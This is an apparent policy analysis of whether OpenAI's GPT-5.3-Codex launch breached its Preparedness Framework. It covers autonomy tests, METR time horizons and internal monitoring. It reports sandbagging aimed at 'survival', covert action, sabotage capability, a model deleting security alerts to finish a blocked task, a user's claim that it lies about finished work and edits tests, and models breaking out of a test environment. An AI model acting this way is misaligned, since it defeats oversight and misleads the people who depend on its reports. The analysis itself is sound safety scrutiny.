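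The unconditional reading is the better interpretation of what OpenAI published, mainly because of the requirement's plain wording and the way Appendix C.2 deals with autonomy. None of this shows what OpenAI privately meant in April 2025.

### The two readings applied to four invented models

The table shows whether the framework would require misalignment safeguards for each model if OpenAI used it on a large scale inside the company.

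| Invented model | Unconditional reading | Conditional reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in cybersecurity, with long-range autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| High in cybersecurity, with good evidence of no long-range autonomy | Yes, but that evidence may be enough to satisfy the requirement | No |
| High in cybersecurity, with autonomy unmeasured | Yes, and OpenAI has to rely on other evidence | No clear answer |
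| High in biology only, with long-range autonomy | No, but the framework calls for a misalignment report | No, but the framework calls for a misalignment report |

The argument about the framework's wording no longer matters when a cyber-capable model has long-range autonomy. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) then quoted Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, as saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asking where the safeguards were. If he is right about the model's autonomy, OpenAI cannot use its February defence again. He would still need to show large-scale internal deployment, which a model's behaviour during a test does not establish. OpenAI had not released one of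 the two models, and had said it was treating the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity.

If good tests show that a model lacks autonomy, the readings differ formally but lead to similar results. The unconditional reading requires OpenAI to document the tests and the Safety Advisory Group to accept them. This extra burden would be modest, though the group might want more if it saw a plausible route to severe harm that required little autonomy, such as sabotage spread over many short coding tasks.

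The two readings differ most when a model's autonomy has not been measured. On the unconditional reading, OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards and cannot rely on the model's lack of autonomy, because it has no suitable tests to prove it. It would need to show, for instance, that its oversight is effective or that the system around the model prevents harm. On the conditional reading, OpenAI's obligations depend on how the uncertainty is treated. If the requirement begins only when OpenAI finds autonomy, a company with poor tests has fewer duties than one with good tests, which gives it a reason not to improve them. If OpenAI must assume autonomy until it can show otherwise, the result is almost the same as on the unconditional reading.

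GPT-5.3-Codex most resembles this unmeasured model. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it did not have robust evaluations or a threshold for long-range autonomy. OpenAI would presumably class GPT-5.3-Codex with the models that lack autonomy, based on its proxy tests and expert judgment, so the quality of that evidence matters on either reading.

Under the unconditional reading, a biology model that can act alone would call only for a misalignment report, and only as a potential response, while a cyber-capable model that cannot act alone would face a firm requirement. The danger OpenAI describes in the cybersecurity row makes this oddity less troubling. A model with strong hacking skills might disable the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to notice every other problem, including the first signs of autonomy, so there is reason to have protections ready before anyone has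 confirmed that the model can act alone. OpenAI could also satisfy the requirement for the cyber-capable model by proving that the model lacks autonomy.

### How outside readers understood the rule

The most useful outside reading is *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), a critical review from April 2025, the month OpenAI published version 2 and ten months before this dispute. Stein-Perlman listed what High cybersecurity capability would trigger and included misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, qualified with "probably". He explained in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear".

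In another footnote, Stein-Perlman discussed the rule in the Research Categories table and Appendix C.2's claim about a lack of autonomous capability. He thought OpenAI might take steps against misalignment if a model combined long-range autonomy with High capability in any Tracked Category, but he found the text confusing. He also questioned whether, or when, OpenAI would measure the Research Categories. Later in the review, he observed that OpenAI's promise to publish results did not cover long-range autonomy, which he said "may be the crucial capability for triggering misalignment safeguards".

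Stein-Perlman's review is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous. He noticed the possible condition without prompting from OpenAI, which he called "very untrustworthy on AI safety" in the same review. But he thought the unconditional reading was "probably" right. His review also makes OpenAI's statement that it had "recently realized" the problem less persuasive, since a member of the public had pointed it out within weeks of the framework's publication, although there is no evidence that OpenAI read the review.

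The critics who commented after the launch were more certain. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote on X that OpenAI appeared to be blaming ambiguous criteria instead of admitting it had not followed its plan. Nolan quotes the post, in which Calvin said he had read the relevant documents and that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The quoted passage contains no detailed argument about the rule's wording.

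In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also concluded that OpenAI had broken the misalignment requirement, which he considered unambiguous and the right policy. He said he had seen no credible argument to the contrary, though he praised OpenAI for treating the model as High when it could not rule that level out. Like Calvin, he asserted that the wording was clear without addressing the passages that suggest otherwise, and their confidence is hard to reconcile with Stein-Perlman's footnotes.

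Mowshowitz also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into the matter and found the company's explanations unconvincing. He calls Adler "a tough crowd" but agrees with him. Mowshowitz does not give Adler's reasoning, so his account adds a well-informed opinion but no new argument about the framework's wording.

Nolan's July article shows how naturally a reader can arrive at the unconditional reading. She lists misalignment protections for heavy internal use among the measures that a High rating is supposed to trigger, without mentioning autonomy. She gives OpenAI's narrower interpretation later, when she recounts the February dispute.

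In an earlier post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz had objected to OpenAI's decision to make long-range autonomy a Research Category. He argued that the danger was developing quickly enough that OpenAI should track it at the top level. Autonomy would then have had High and Critical thresholds, and even under the conditional reading, the misalignment requirement would have begun at a definite point.

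After the launch, Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI was in breach even if its reading of the framework was correct. In his view, a developer that cannot rule out High autonomy has to treat the model as High in autonomy until it can. The framework has no High level for autonomy, but his argument is otherwise close to the Midas Project's and has the same gap, because nothing in the framework explicitly requires OpenAI to assume that a model has a Research Category capability that has not been measured.

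## Whether the model lacked long-range autonomy

GPT-5.3-Codex probably lacked long-range autonomy, if the term means the ability to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack alone. But OpenAI had no test that could have established this, and some of its own results suggested that the model could work independently for long stretches. Even if OpenAI is right about the wording of its framework, its defence still depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy.

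### What the definition requires

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to realise a High threat through a "long-horizon" sequence of actions without human direction. If an attack requires social engineering, which means deceiving people to gain access or information, the model must also succeed at that.

OpenAI does not specify how many hours or steps make a sequence "long-horizon". The sequence has to be long enough for the threat in question, and in cybersecurity that standard is hard to meet. In the system card, OpenAI describes the operations it worries about as sustained campaigns that combine several capabilities, often with custom tools and infrastructure. It distinguishes these from ordinary cybercrime such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware. A model could work alone for a day on a hard programming problem and still be far from able to run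 such a campaign.

A model may need less long-range autonomy to get past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring, which is the danger that misalignment safeguards address. A model in internal use is already running on the company's systems, so it might need far fewer steps to disable a monitor than an outside attacker would need for a campaign against a hardened target. It also might not have to deceive anyone. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which of these threats the model must be able to carry out. The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex gives much more reason to think it couldn't carry out such a campaign than to think it couldn't disable a monitor.

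"Human direction" is also open to interpretation. Testers nearly always give a model its goal, so if a goal counts as direction, ordinary tests can't detect long-range autonomy. It makes more sense to count only guidance given while the model is working.

The definition is at least clear that long-range autonomy depends only on ability. OpenAI defines two other Research Categories, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), by both the model's ability to do these things and its propensity to do them. A model that has never misbehaved could therefore have long-range autonomy, so evidence of good behaviour doesn't help OpenAI show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

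OpenAI had set no threshold for long-range autonomy, so no test score would have forced it to conclude that the model had the capability.

### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI cited proxy evaluations and internal experts to support its claim that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy. A proxy evaluation measures something that is easier to test than the capability of interest but should rise and fall with it. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the internal experts included the Safety Advisory Group.

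OpenAI had been more cautious in the system card, where it wrote only that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the necessary autonomy. It did not mention expert judgment about autonomy there. OpenAI did not explain in either the card or the statement to Nolan what the experts examined, what question they answered or whether any of them disagreed.

The experts' judgment still deserves some weight. OpenAI's staff had used early versions of the model in their own work, and people who watch a model every day are likely to notice if it can run a complicated project without help. The Safety Advisory Group had also seen an internal Safeguards Report with more detail than OpenAI published. But the experts worked for the company whose launch depended on the answer, and outsiders can't check their reasoning.

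Outsiders know little more about the proxies. OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked robust evaluations and a threshold for long-range autonomy, and it named only one proxy, Terminal-Bench, which gives a model a task and a command line in a closed computing environment and checks the result with automated tests. OpenAI did not give the model's score in that passage, but its launch announcement reported a rise from 64.0% to 77.3%.

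A gain of 13 percentage points on Terminal-Bench is an odd basis for claiming that a model lacks autonomy. The benchmark is nearly useless for this purpose because, as OpenAI could rightly point out, even a perfect score on such tasks would fall far short of a cyber campaign. A very low score might have shown that a model was too weak to act alone for long, but a score of 77.3% does not, and OpenAI has not said what score would have worried it.

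Terminal-Bench could overstate or understate a model's autonomy. It could overstate it because each task comes with a clear goal, nobody is trying to stop the model, and no person has to be deceived. A model that does well there might be unable to find its way around a real company's network. The benchmark could understate autonomy because tasks with a definite end can't show how long a model would keep going, and a model that fails a quarter of them might still succeed at an attack if it can try repeatedly. Better software around the model, such as better tools or a better way of saving its notes, can also let it work considerably longer.

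OpenAI could have cited two other tests in its favour. Monorepo-Bench asks a model to make changes to a large internal codebase, and GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessors. On OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 research and engineering problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI used these tests to assess self-improvement, but they involve the kind of extended technical work that an autonomous model would have to do. The results suggest that the gain on Terminal-Bench did not reflect a large general increase in autonomy.

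Any of these scores could also be too low because the model deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged". Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI reports no sandbagging on Terminal-Bench or the cybersecurity tests, so Apollo's finding is only a reason to treat the scores with caution.

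GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's tests of sabotaging AI research, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo also warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, as OpenAI's argument about autonomy does. However, the sabotage tasks were short and Apollo explicitly told the model to carry out the sabotage, so the scores are weak evidence about long-range autonomy.

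### Signs that the model could work alone for long periods

OpenAI saw "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the Cyber Range results and wrote that the model's results across its three cybersecurity benchmarks showed "proficiency in autonomous operations". A model can improve and be proficient without meeting the framework's definition, but both statements describe the same capability that OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated.

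In one scenario OpenAI tested, the model had to control a compromised machine through channels that kept failing. The attack was simple, but it required patience, a lot of guesswork and repeated checks to find out which channels worked. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had seen do this reliably. In another scenario, the model had to realise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, figure out how it worked and then break into the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed, while GPT-5.3-Codex worked out the whole attack alone.

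The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, saw the model keep working for much longer. According to OpenAI, the tens of hours of analysis that CAISI observed used at least 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still producing new results. No model of this kind can process 50 million tokens at once, so GPT-5.3-Codex relied on compaction, in which a model condenses its earlier work and continues from the shorter version. Earlier models tended to lose track of what they were doing over long tasks, and CAISI's observation suggests that this had become less of an obstacle.

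This is the best public evidence that the model could sustain a long sequence of actions, but it covers only that part of the definition. CAISI's specialists may have guided the model, and finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. A model could search code for days and still be unable to enter a defended network, stay hidden and reach its target.

### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has the best-known outside measurements of how AI models perform on long tasks. METR is a nonprofit research institute that tests advanced AI systems, and it updates the page regularly. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

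METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a post on the uncertainty in its estimates. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter than h for current models.

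METR published its estimate for GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. It added an estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February, ten days after Fortune reported the dispute. Wikipedia's *METR* lists the following figures, including those for two models from Anthropic, a rival developer.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 41 min |
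| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |

GPT-5.2 had the longest time horizon in this list when METR added it. It is probably the model the Midas Project meant when it said that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work. The group implied that GPT-5.3-Codex must be at least as autonomous. METR's later figures show that the two models are practically level. GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon is about 65% longer than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from three months earlier.

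These numbers are all imprecise. In a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR says the uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction, which for GPT-5.3-Codex would mean a range of about three to thirteen hours.

METR also revised its estimates on 3 March 2026, when it corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. Wikipedia has the corrected figure for that model but apparently the original figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. A full 20% reduction would leave GPT-5.3-Codex at about 5 hours 12 minutes. METR found that other reasonable curves could lower recent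 results by up to 35%. The choice of tasks matters even more, since the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January.

Even after these corrections, METR's work indicates that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete a fair share of technical tasks that take a skilled person several hours. That ability still falls far short of the framework's definition of long-range autonomy.

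A time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, and METR's page explicitly says that it does not measure how long a model can act without supervision. A model with a six-hour time horizon might finish a task that takes people six hours in one hour, or keep working for thirty. CAISI's "tens of hours" seems to refer to the model's own working time, so the two figures can't be compared.

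METR's tasks are also less messy than an attack. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal that a computer can check, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work. According to METR, none of the tasks involves an extended exchange with a person, so they cannot test social engineering. Time horizons also depend on the kind of work, and METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The longest tasks take a person less than 30 hours, but the campaigns OpenAI describes could occupy a skilled team for far longer.

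These differences mostly suggest that time horizons overstate a model's ability to attack alone, but some suggest the opposite. METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces. Parts of a cyber campaign can be split this way, such as scanning thousands of machines for the same flaw, so a model might manage a campaign much longer than its time horizon. A success rate of 50% may also be the wrong standard. METR's two figures for GPT-5.3-Codex imply a roughly 30% chance of success on a task that takes a person 24 hours. That estimate is probably too high, because METR believes its curves are still too shallow. But a chance well below 50% could be enough for an attacker who can try many times, while an attacker who must avoid detection might need to succeed almost every time.

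### What the model failed to do

OpenAI has a better argument that the model lacked autonomy than the one it made publicly. The model failed at several tasks that most closely resemble a real autonomous attack.

GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage operations in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. It also failed two of OpenAI's hardest Cyber Range scenarios, which required it to evade defensive software and forge a trusted certificate to intercept network traffic. A campaign against a hardened target would need skills like these. If the definition refers to such campaigns, the failures are fairly strong evidence that the model did not meet it.

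Another point in OpenAI's favour is Irregular's report that the model often stopped before solving a challenge. It asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to, and Irregular had to make it resume. A model with long-range autonomy would presumably not need such prompting. But it would be a mistake to rely heavily on this weakness, because a few lines of code could restart the model automatically.

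The details of the failed evasion scenario are less reassuring. The task was to break into a second machine without setting off too many alerts. GPT-5.3-Codex's first attempts triggered the alerts, and the system blocked it from finishing. The model then searched the machine and found a key in a log left over from setup. It used the key to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. OpenAI called this and a similar case "realistic but unintended tradecraft". After OpenAI closed the gap, the model kept trying similar methods without success.

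The episode is evidence of GPT-5.3-Codex's ability, which is all that the definition covers. It isn't evidence that the model would turn against its developer, because OpenAI had instructed it to attack. According to the framework, the concern with cyber-capable models is that they could get past monitoring, and GPT-5.3-Codex did this in a simulated network, by a route that the designers had not foreseen. OpenAI's real systems are presumably much better defended. Still, the result makes it harder to be confident that the model lacked the autonomy relevant to internal deployment, even if it was far from able to run a campaign against a power company.

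### Different standards of proof

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because the model had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed misalignment safeguards even on the conditional reading.

Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI wrote that its tests indicated it could "rule out High" for self-improvement, and that it could not do so for cybersecurity. It said neither about long-range autonomy, for which it reported only a lack of evidence.

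The best defence of the difference is that OpenAI took its precaution in cybersecurity because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach every pass mark. OpenAI had not treated earlier models as High merely because their abilities were uncertain. On this view, it followed the same rule in both cases, which was to assume a capability once there was positive evidence for it. Acting on doubt alone looks unworkable, because no developer can prove that a model lacks every dangerous ability, and OpenAI would have to assume the worst about each capability it didn't yet know how to measure.

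OpenAI can add that its promises about Research Categories are weaker. This defence is reasonable up to a point, but the precaution could be triggered in cybersecurity only because OpenAI had set pass marks there. It set none for autonomy, so nothing could trigger the precaution. A lack of positive evidence suggests that the model lacked the capability only if the tests would have detected it, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. There were also positive signs, including the higher Terminal-Bench score, the long operations in Cyber Range and CAISI's figure of tens of hours. OpenAI might have had good reasons to find these signs insufficient, but it did not publish those reasons.

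Because the framework's two definitions overlap, ruling out long-range autonomy would also have let OpenAI rule out the automation of whole cyber operations without guidance, yet it wrote that it could not rule out end-to-end automation. OpenAI could distinguish the two capabilities by pointing to human steering, or to social engineering, which its tests left out. But it did not draw either distinction in the card or in its statement to Nolan, and it had no robust test to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy under either one.

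OpenAI is also not always free to interpret uncertain results favourably just because a risk is in a Research Category. For sandbagging, which is another Research Category, the framework lists two possible responses when a model may be hiding its abilities. OpenAI can find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or use "a conservative upper bound" on the model's ability. The framework has no such instruction for long-range autonomy, so OpenAI did not break an explicit rule by being less careful there. But it had already recognised that a developer with unreliable tests should lean towards the higher estimate.

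A developer can argue that a capability is absent without perfect proof. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors for two threats, the automation of AI research and a model's escape and replication. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and found no changes in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools that would make either threat much more likely. METR was not fully independent, since OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, but readers could see which threats it had considered and how capable, at most, it thought the model might be. OpenAI published no comparable argument about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex.

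## What safeguards against misalignment OpenAI had in place

OpenAI had some safeguards against misalignment when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but its system card did not show that they met the standard in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use, the most important of these safeguards, was not good enough. Even on the unconditional reading, OpenAI would have complied if its safeguards met that standard, so whether it breached the framework depends on how good they were.

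### What the High standard demands

Appendix C.2 of the framework, which covers the High standard for misalignment safeguards, contains no checklist and no pass marks. Instead, OpenAI describes a result: its safeguards should sufficiently minimise the risk that a misaligned model gets around human control and causes severe harm. OpenAI can show this by establishing one or more of five claims for each plausible known route to such harm:

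1. Lack of autonomous capability: the model cannot carry out tasks on its own, including the harmful ones.
2. Value alignment: the model consistently applies human values in new situations, even without instructions, and shows few enough signs of deception or scheming.
3. Instruction alignment: the model reliably follows instructions, even vague ones, and those instructions rule out the routes to severe harm.
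4. Reliable oversight: people and other AI systems watch the model's actions, and they detect and prevent harm or attempts to subvert safeguards.
5. System architecture: the model lacks the permissions, connections or lasting presence on a system that it would need to cause the harm.

In effect, the claim about autonomy is that the model can't cause severe harm, the claims about values and instructions are that it won't, and the claims about oversight and architecture are that something would stop it if it tried.

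OpenAI doesn't need to establish all five. A model without a network connection can't copy itself out of the company, whatever its values. But cutting the connection wouldn't stop a model from putting flaws into the code its users asked for, so OpenAI would need another claim to address that risk.

Appendix C.2 also suggests safeguards for each claim and ways of testing them. OpenAI says these examples are illustrative, not a definitive list, and that many of the techniques need further research. OpenAI's not using one of them therefore doesn't prove a breach. The appendix on security controls is firmer, listing practices that OpenAI "will require" for High models.

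OpenAI can choose which safeguards to use, but it says in the Preparedness Framework that it will set a level of effectiveness for each one to reach. The Safeguards Report has to give details of how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, ask for more testing, or find them insufficient and propose changes.

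### How widely OpenAI used the model internally

The requirement applies only to "large-scale" internal deployment. That term is undefined and could refer to the number of staff who use a model, the amount of work it does or the importance of the systems it can reach. In its launch announcement, OpenAI does not say how many staff used the model or what share of work it did, but the uses it describes are hard to reconcile with a small trial.

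OpenAI's research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for GPT-5.3-Codex, propose fixes and build tools for comparing the new model's behaviour with earlier models'. Engineers used it to adapt the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and to trace faults that were affecting customers. During early testing, one researcher had GPT-5.3-Codex estimate its own productivity by writing simple classifiers and running them over all the session logs. A data scientist used it to build new data pipelines. OpenAI wrote that many of its researchers and engineers said their jobs were fundamentally different from two months earlier.

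Some of these passages refer only to Codex, the product, so older models may have done part of the work. But OpenAI names GPT-5.3-Codex in several examples, and in the system card it cites the model as an example of those it had deployed internally. OpenAI also mentions in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model it released in March, that it had monitored GPT-5.3-Codex "in internal production".

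OpenAI's staff used early versions of the model to debug its training and diagnose its test results, which are two of the main ways a developer would discover that a model was misaligned. In its launch announcement, OpenAI presented this practice purely as an achievement. Mowshowitz wrote that a model helping to create itself raises "obvious issues" and that OpenAI had not properly reckoned with them. He also quoted Anthropic's warning about its own Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure its capabilities.

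### OpenAI's evidence for each of the five claims

The table groups OpenAI's statements, including what its spokesperson told Nolan about expert judgment, under the five claims. OpenAI did not organise its system card around these claims.

| Claim | What OpenAI reported | What it conceded or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | No sign of long-range autonomy in proxy tests or expert judgment | No robust tests and no threshold |
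| Value alignment | Monitoring that suggested a low propensity for misalignment; low rates of covert action in Apollo Research's tests | No figures from the monitoring; some covert action and sandbagging in Apollo's tests |
| Instruction alignment | Training against destroying users' work and against harmful cyber requests | Training aimed at accidents and misuse, with some failures remaining |
| Reliable oversight | Monitoring of all internal Codex use through standard software | Review only after the fact, inadequate for a Safeguards Report |
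| System architecture | Sandboxes, with network access off by default | Users can loosen the limits; no account of the settings staff used |

The claim about autonomy would be the most useful to OpenAI, because a model that can't act alone has few ways to cause severe harm. OpenAI's evidence for it was weak, as its admission about testing shows. In March, OpenAI added that it had seen "limited coherence and goal sustenance" while monitoring models such as GPT-5.3-Codex. This supports the claim, but OpenAI gave no data.

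OpenAI describes one piece of training for instruction alignment that closely matches a suggestion in Appendix C.2. Coding agents can delete or overwrite a user's files when they misread a simple instruction such as "clean the folder". OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found changes the user had made during the task. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Mowshowitz gives the resulting score for avoiding destructive actions as 88%, up from 76% and, before that, 66%.

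This safeguard seems to have worked fairly well, but it deals with an agent that is careless with files, which is a very different problem from one that sabotages research. OpenAI also says in the appendix that lying to users to appease them would count as evidence against instruction alignment. Christopher Ehrlich, a user whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that GPT-5.3-Codex "will still lie about finishing work" and change tests so that its code passes, as he says all other models do. One user's complaint after the launch is weak evidence, but it describes the sort of behaviour that OpenAI said it would look for.

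The architectural safeguards are harder to assess. In the cloud, each Codex agent runs in an isolated container, with network access off by default. On a user's own computer, it runs in a sandbox and can edit files only in the current workspace. OpenAI originally gave the cloud version no network access, then let users enable it for each project because agents often need to download software. Users working locally can also approve commands to run outside the sandbox with full access.

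OpenAI describes these as settings of its product and doesn't say in the card whether its own staff used the same ones. At the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex was adjusting the number of processors that served the public, so at least one internal copy presumably had some control over live systems. Its permissions might have been very narrow, perhaps allowing it to change only that number. An argument from system architecture would depend on such details, which OpenAI did not publish.

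Some of OpenAI's measures against human attackers would also help against a misaligned model. For instance, its limits on data leaving its systems would make it harder for a model to copy itself out. In Appendix C.2, OpenAI accepts that safeguards against misuse can complement those against misalignment, but it doesn't suggest that misuse safeguards can replace them.

### Monitoring after the fact

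OpenAI started monitoring its internally deployed models about five months before the launch. The monitoring began as an extension of its work checking models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write before they answer or act) for signs of deception. It covered internal use of Codex only through the company's standard software, so it may have missed staff who ran the model another way. OpenAI doesn't say how common that was.

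The monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed the model's actions only after the model had taken them. OpenAI wrote that, for this reason, the monitoring could not prevent harm, or keep a model from undermining the company's other protections, well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment.

How much the delay matters depends on the harm. If a model inserted a flaw into code, a reviewer who noticed it the next day could often remove it before it did damage. But a report the next day would come too late if the model had already copied itself to an outside computer or disabled the monitoring. OpenAI raises the danger of copying in the system card and the danger of disabled monitoring in the framework.

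The framework does not rule out asynchronous monitoring. OpenAI's examples for the oversight claim include a log that nobody can edit, reviewed for evidence of harm by asynchronous routines with agreed response times. But the claim is that oversight detects and prevents harm, and a later review can prevent harm only if it is quick enough. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring was not.

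OpenAI also suggests in the appendix that testers could train a deliberately hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and check that the monitors catch a large share of its harmful actions. The system card includes no such test of the internal monitoring, and no detection rate or response time for it. For the monitor that watches customers, OpenAI published detection rates and the results of thousands of hours of attacks. That monitor can also block dangerous prompts and answers. It isn't clear from the card whether OpenAI ran it on its own staff's sessions. Even if OpenAI did, it wouldn't have been a full substitute, because it was built to recognise dangerous cybersecurity content, and a misaligned model could do damage with code that looks ordinary.

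OpenAI conceded only that its monitoring was inadequate. Gallagher describes this concession too broadly when she writes that, according to the safety report, OpenAI's measures might not appear to meet the required standard. However, OpenAI did not identify any other safeguard that made up for the inadequate monitoring.

OpenAI also believed that the monitoring gave "signal suggesting" that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. This is compatible with the concession, because monitoring that detects misbehavior too late to stop it can still give a fair idea of how often it happens. Under Appendix C.2, monitoring of past deployments can count as evidence of value alignment, and this may be the best use OpenAI could make of its monitoring system.

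The strength of that evidence depends on how many sessions the system reviewed, what it flagged and how much it missed. OpenAI published none of this. The five months also cover OpenAI's internally deployed models in general, and GPT-5.3-Codex was probably in use for only part of that time.

### What Apollo Research found

Apollo's tests are the only outside evidence in the system card about whether the model deceives people. Apollo tested a near-final version for both what the model can do (capability) and what it tends to do (propensity).

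Apollo measured propensity by looking for "covert action", in which an AI system strategically misrepresents, omits or conceals information that its users or developers would consider important. It found low rates overall, similar to those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI does not give the rates but stresses that they were above zero. Apollo also found that the model sometimes sandbagged even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain doing so.

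The capability results were more worrying. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the sabotage tests, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It also beat its predecessor and the machine learning experts Apollo used for comparison. The scores are averages of the model's best result in ten attempts, so they measure its peak ability more than its reliability.

Apollo gave the model short tasks and told it to commit sabotage, but did not directly test whether the model could hide what it had done, avoid detection or succeed under realistic monitoring. OpenAI was right to point out these limits, but it published no evidence on whether its monitoring would catch a model that attempted sabotage.

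Mowshowitz wrote that this "did not sound like a reassuring report on sabotage". He is right about the model's capability for sabotage, but the results on its propensity were no worse than for earlier models, which is mildly reassuring.

If a model is unable to sabotage research, its inclinations hardly matter. As Apollo warned, its results make it harder to argue that the model is incapable of sabotage, at least for short technical tasks. OpenAI therefore had to rely more on the model's good behaviour, or on oversight and restrictions that would stop it from doing harm. OpenAI had conceded that its monitoring was inadequate and had said little about restrictions on internal use, so the argument for safety depended heavily on the model having little propensity for sabotage.

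A low propensity for misalignment is a weak basis for safety when a company uses a model heavily. Suppose, for illustration, that a model did something seriously misaligned in one of every 100,000 sessions, and that a company ran 20,000 sessions a day. The company could expect an incident about every five days, but a tester who ran a few thousand sessions would probably see none. Most such incidents would fall far short of severe harm, but readers can't tell what "low" means in practice without a rate and a volume of use.

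Appendix C.2 covers models that cause harm because of "subversion by an adversary" as well as those that are misaligned to begin with. In the system card, OpenAI names prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, as a risk of giving Codex internet access. Evidence that the model rarely misbehaves on its own does little to show that it would resist such an attack.

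Apollo's findings also give some reason to doubt the evidence on propensity. A model that sometimes underperforms to avoid restrictions might also behave better when it suspects a test. This concern is speculative, and it applies less to OpenAI's monitoring of real work than to laboratory tests. But OpenAI developed that monitoring from the practice of reading models' reasoning, and Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a monitor could probably translate them, but they make the reasoning slightly harder to follow.

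The framework calls for a safeguards case that holds up against any discovered ability or tendency to undermine safeguards. This may apply to these results, but Apollo's sabotage tests involved damaging another model when instructed to, so they may not count as such a discovery. OpenAI did not discuss whether they do. It reported Apollo's work under sandbagging and did not mention it in the passage on internal deployment.

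### Absent safeguards, insufficient safeguards or an absent report

The Midas Project claimed that the required safeguards did not appear to be in place. This could mean that OpenAI had no such safeguards, that its safeguards were too weak, or that it never assessed them in a Safeguards Report.

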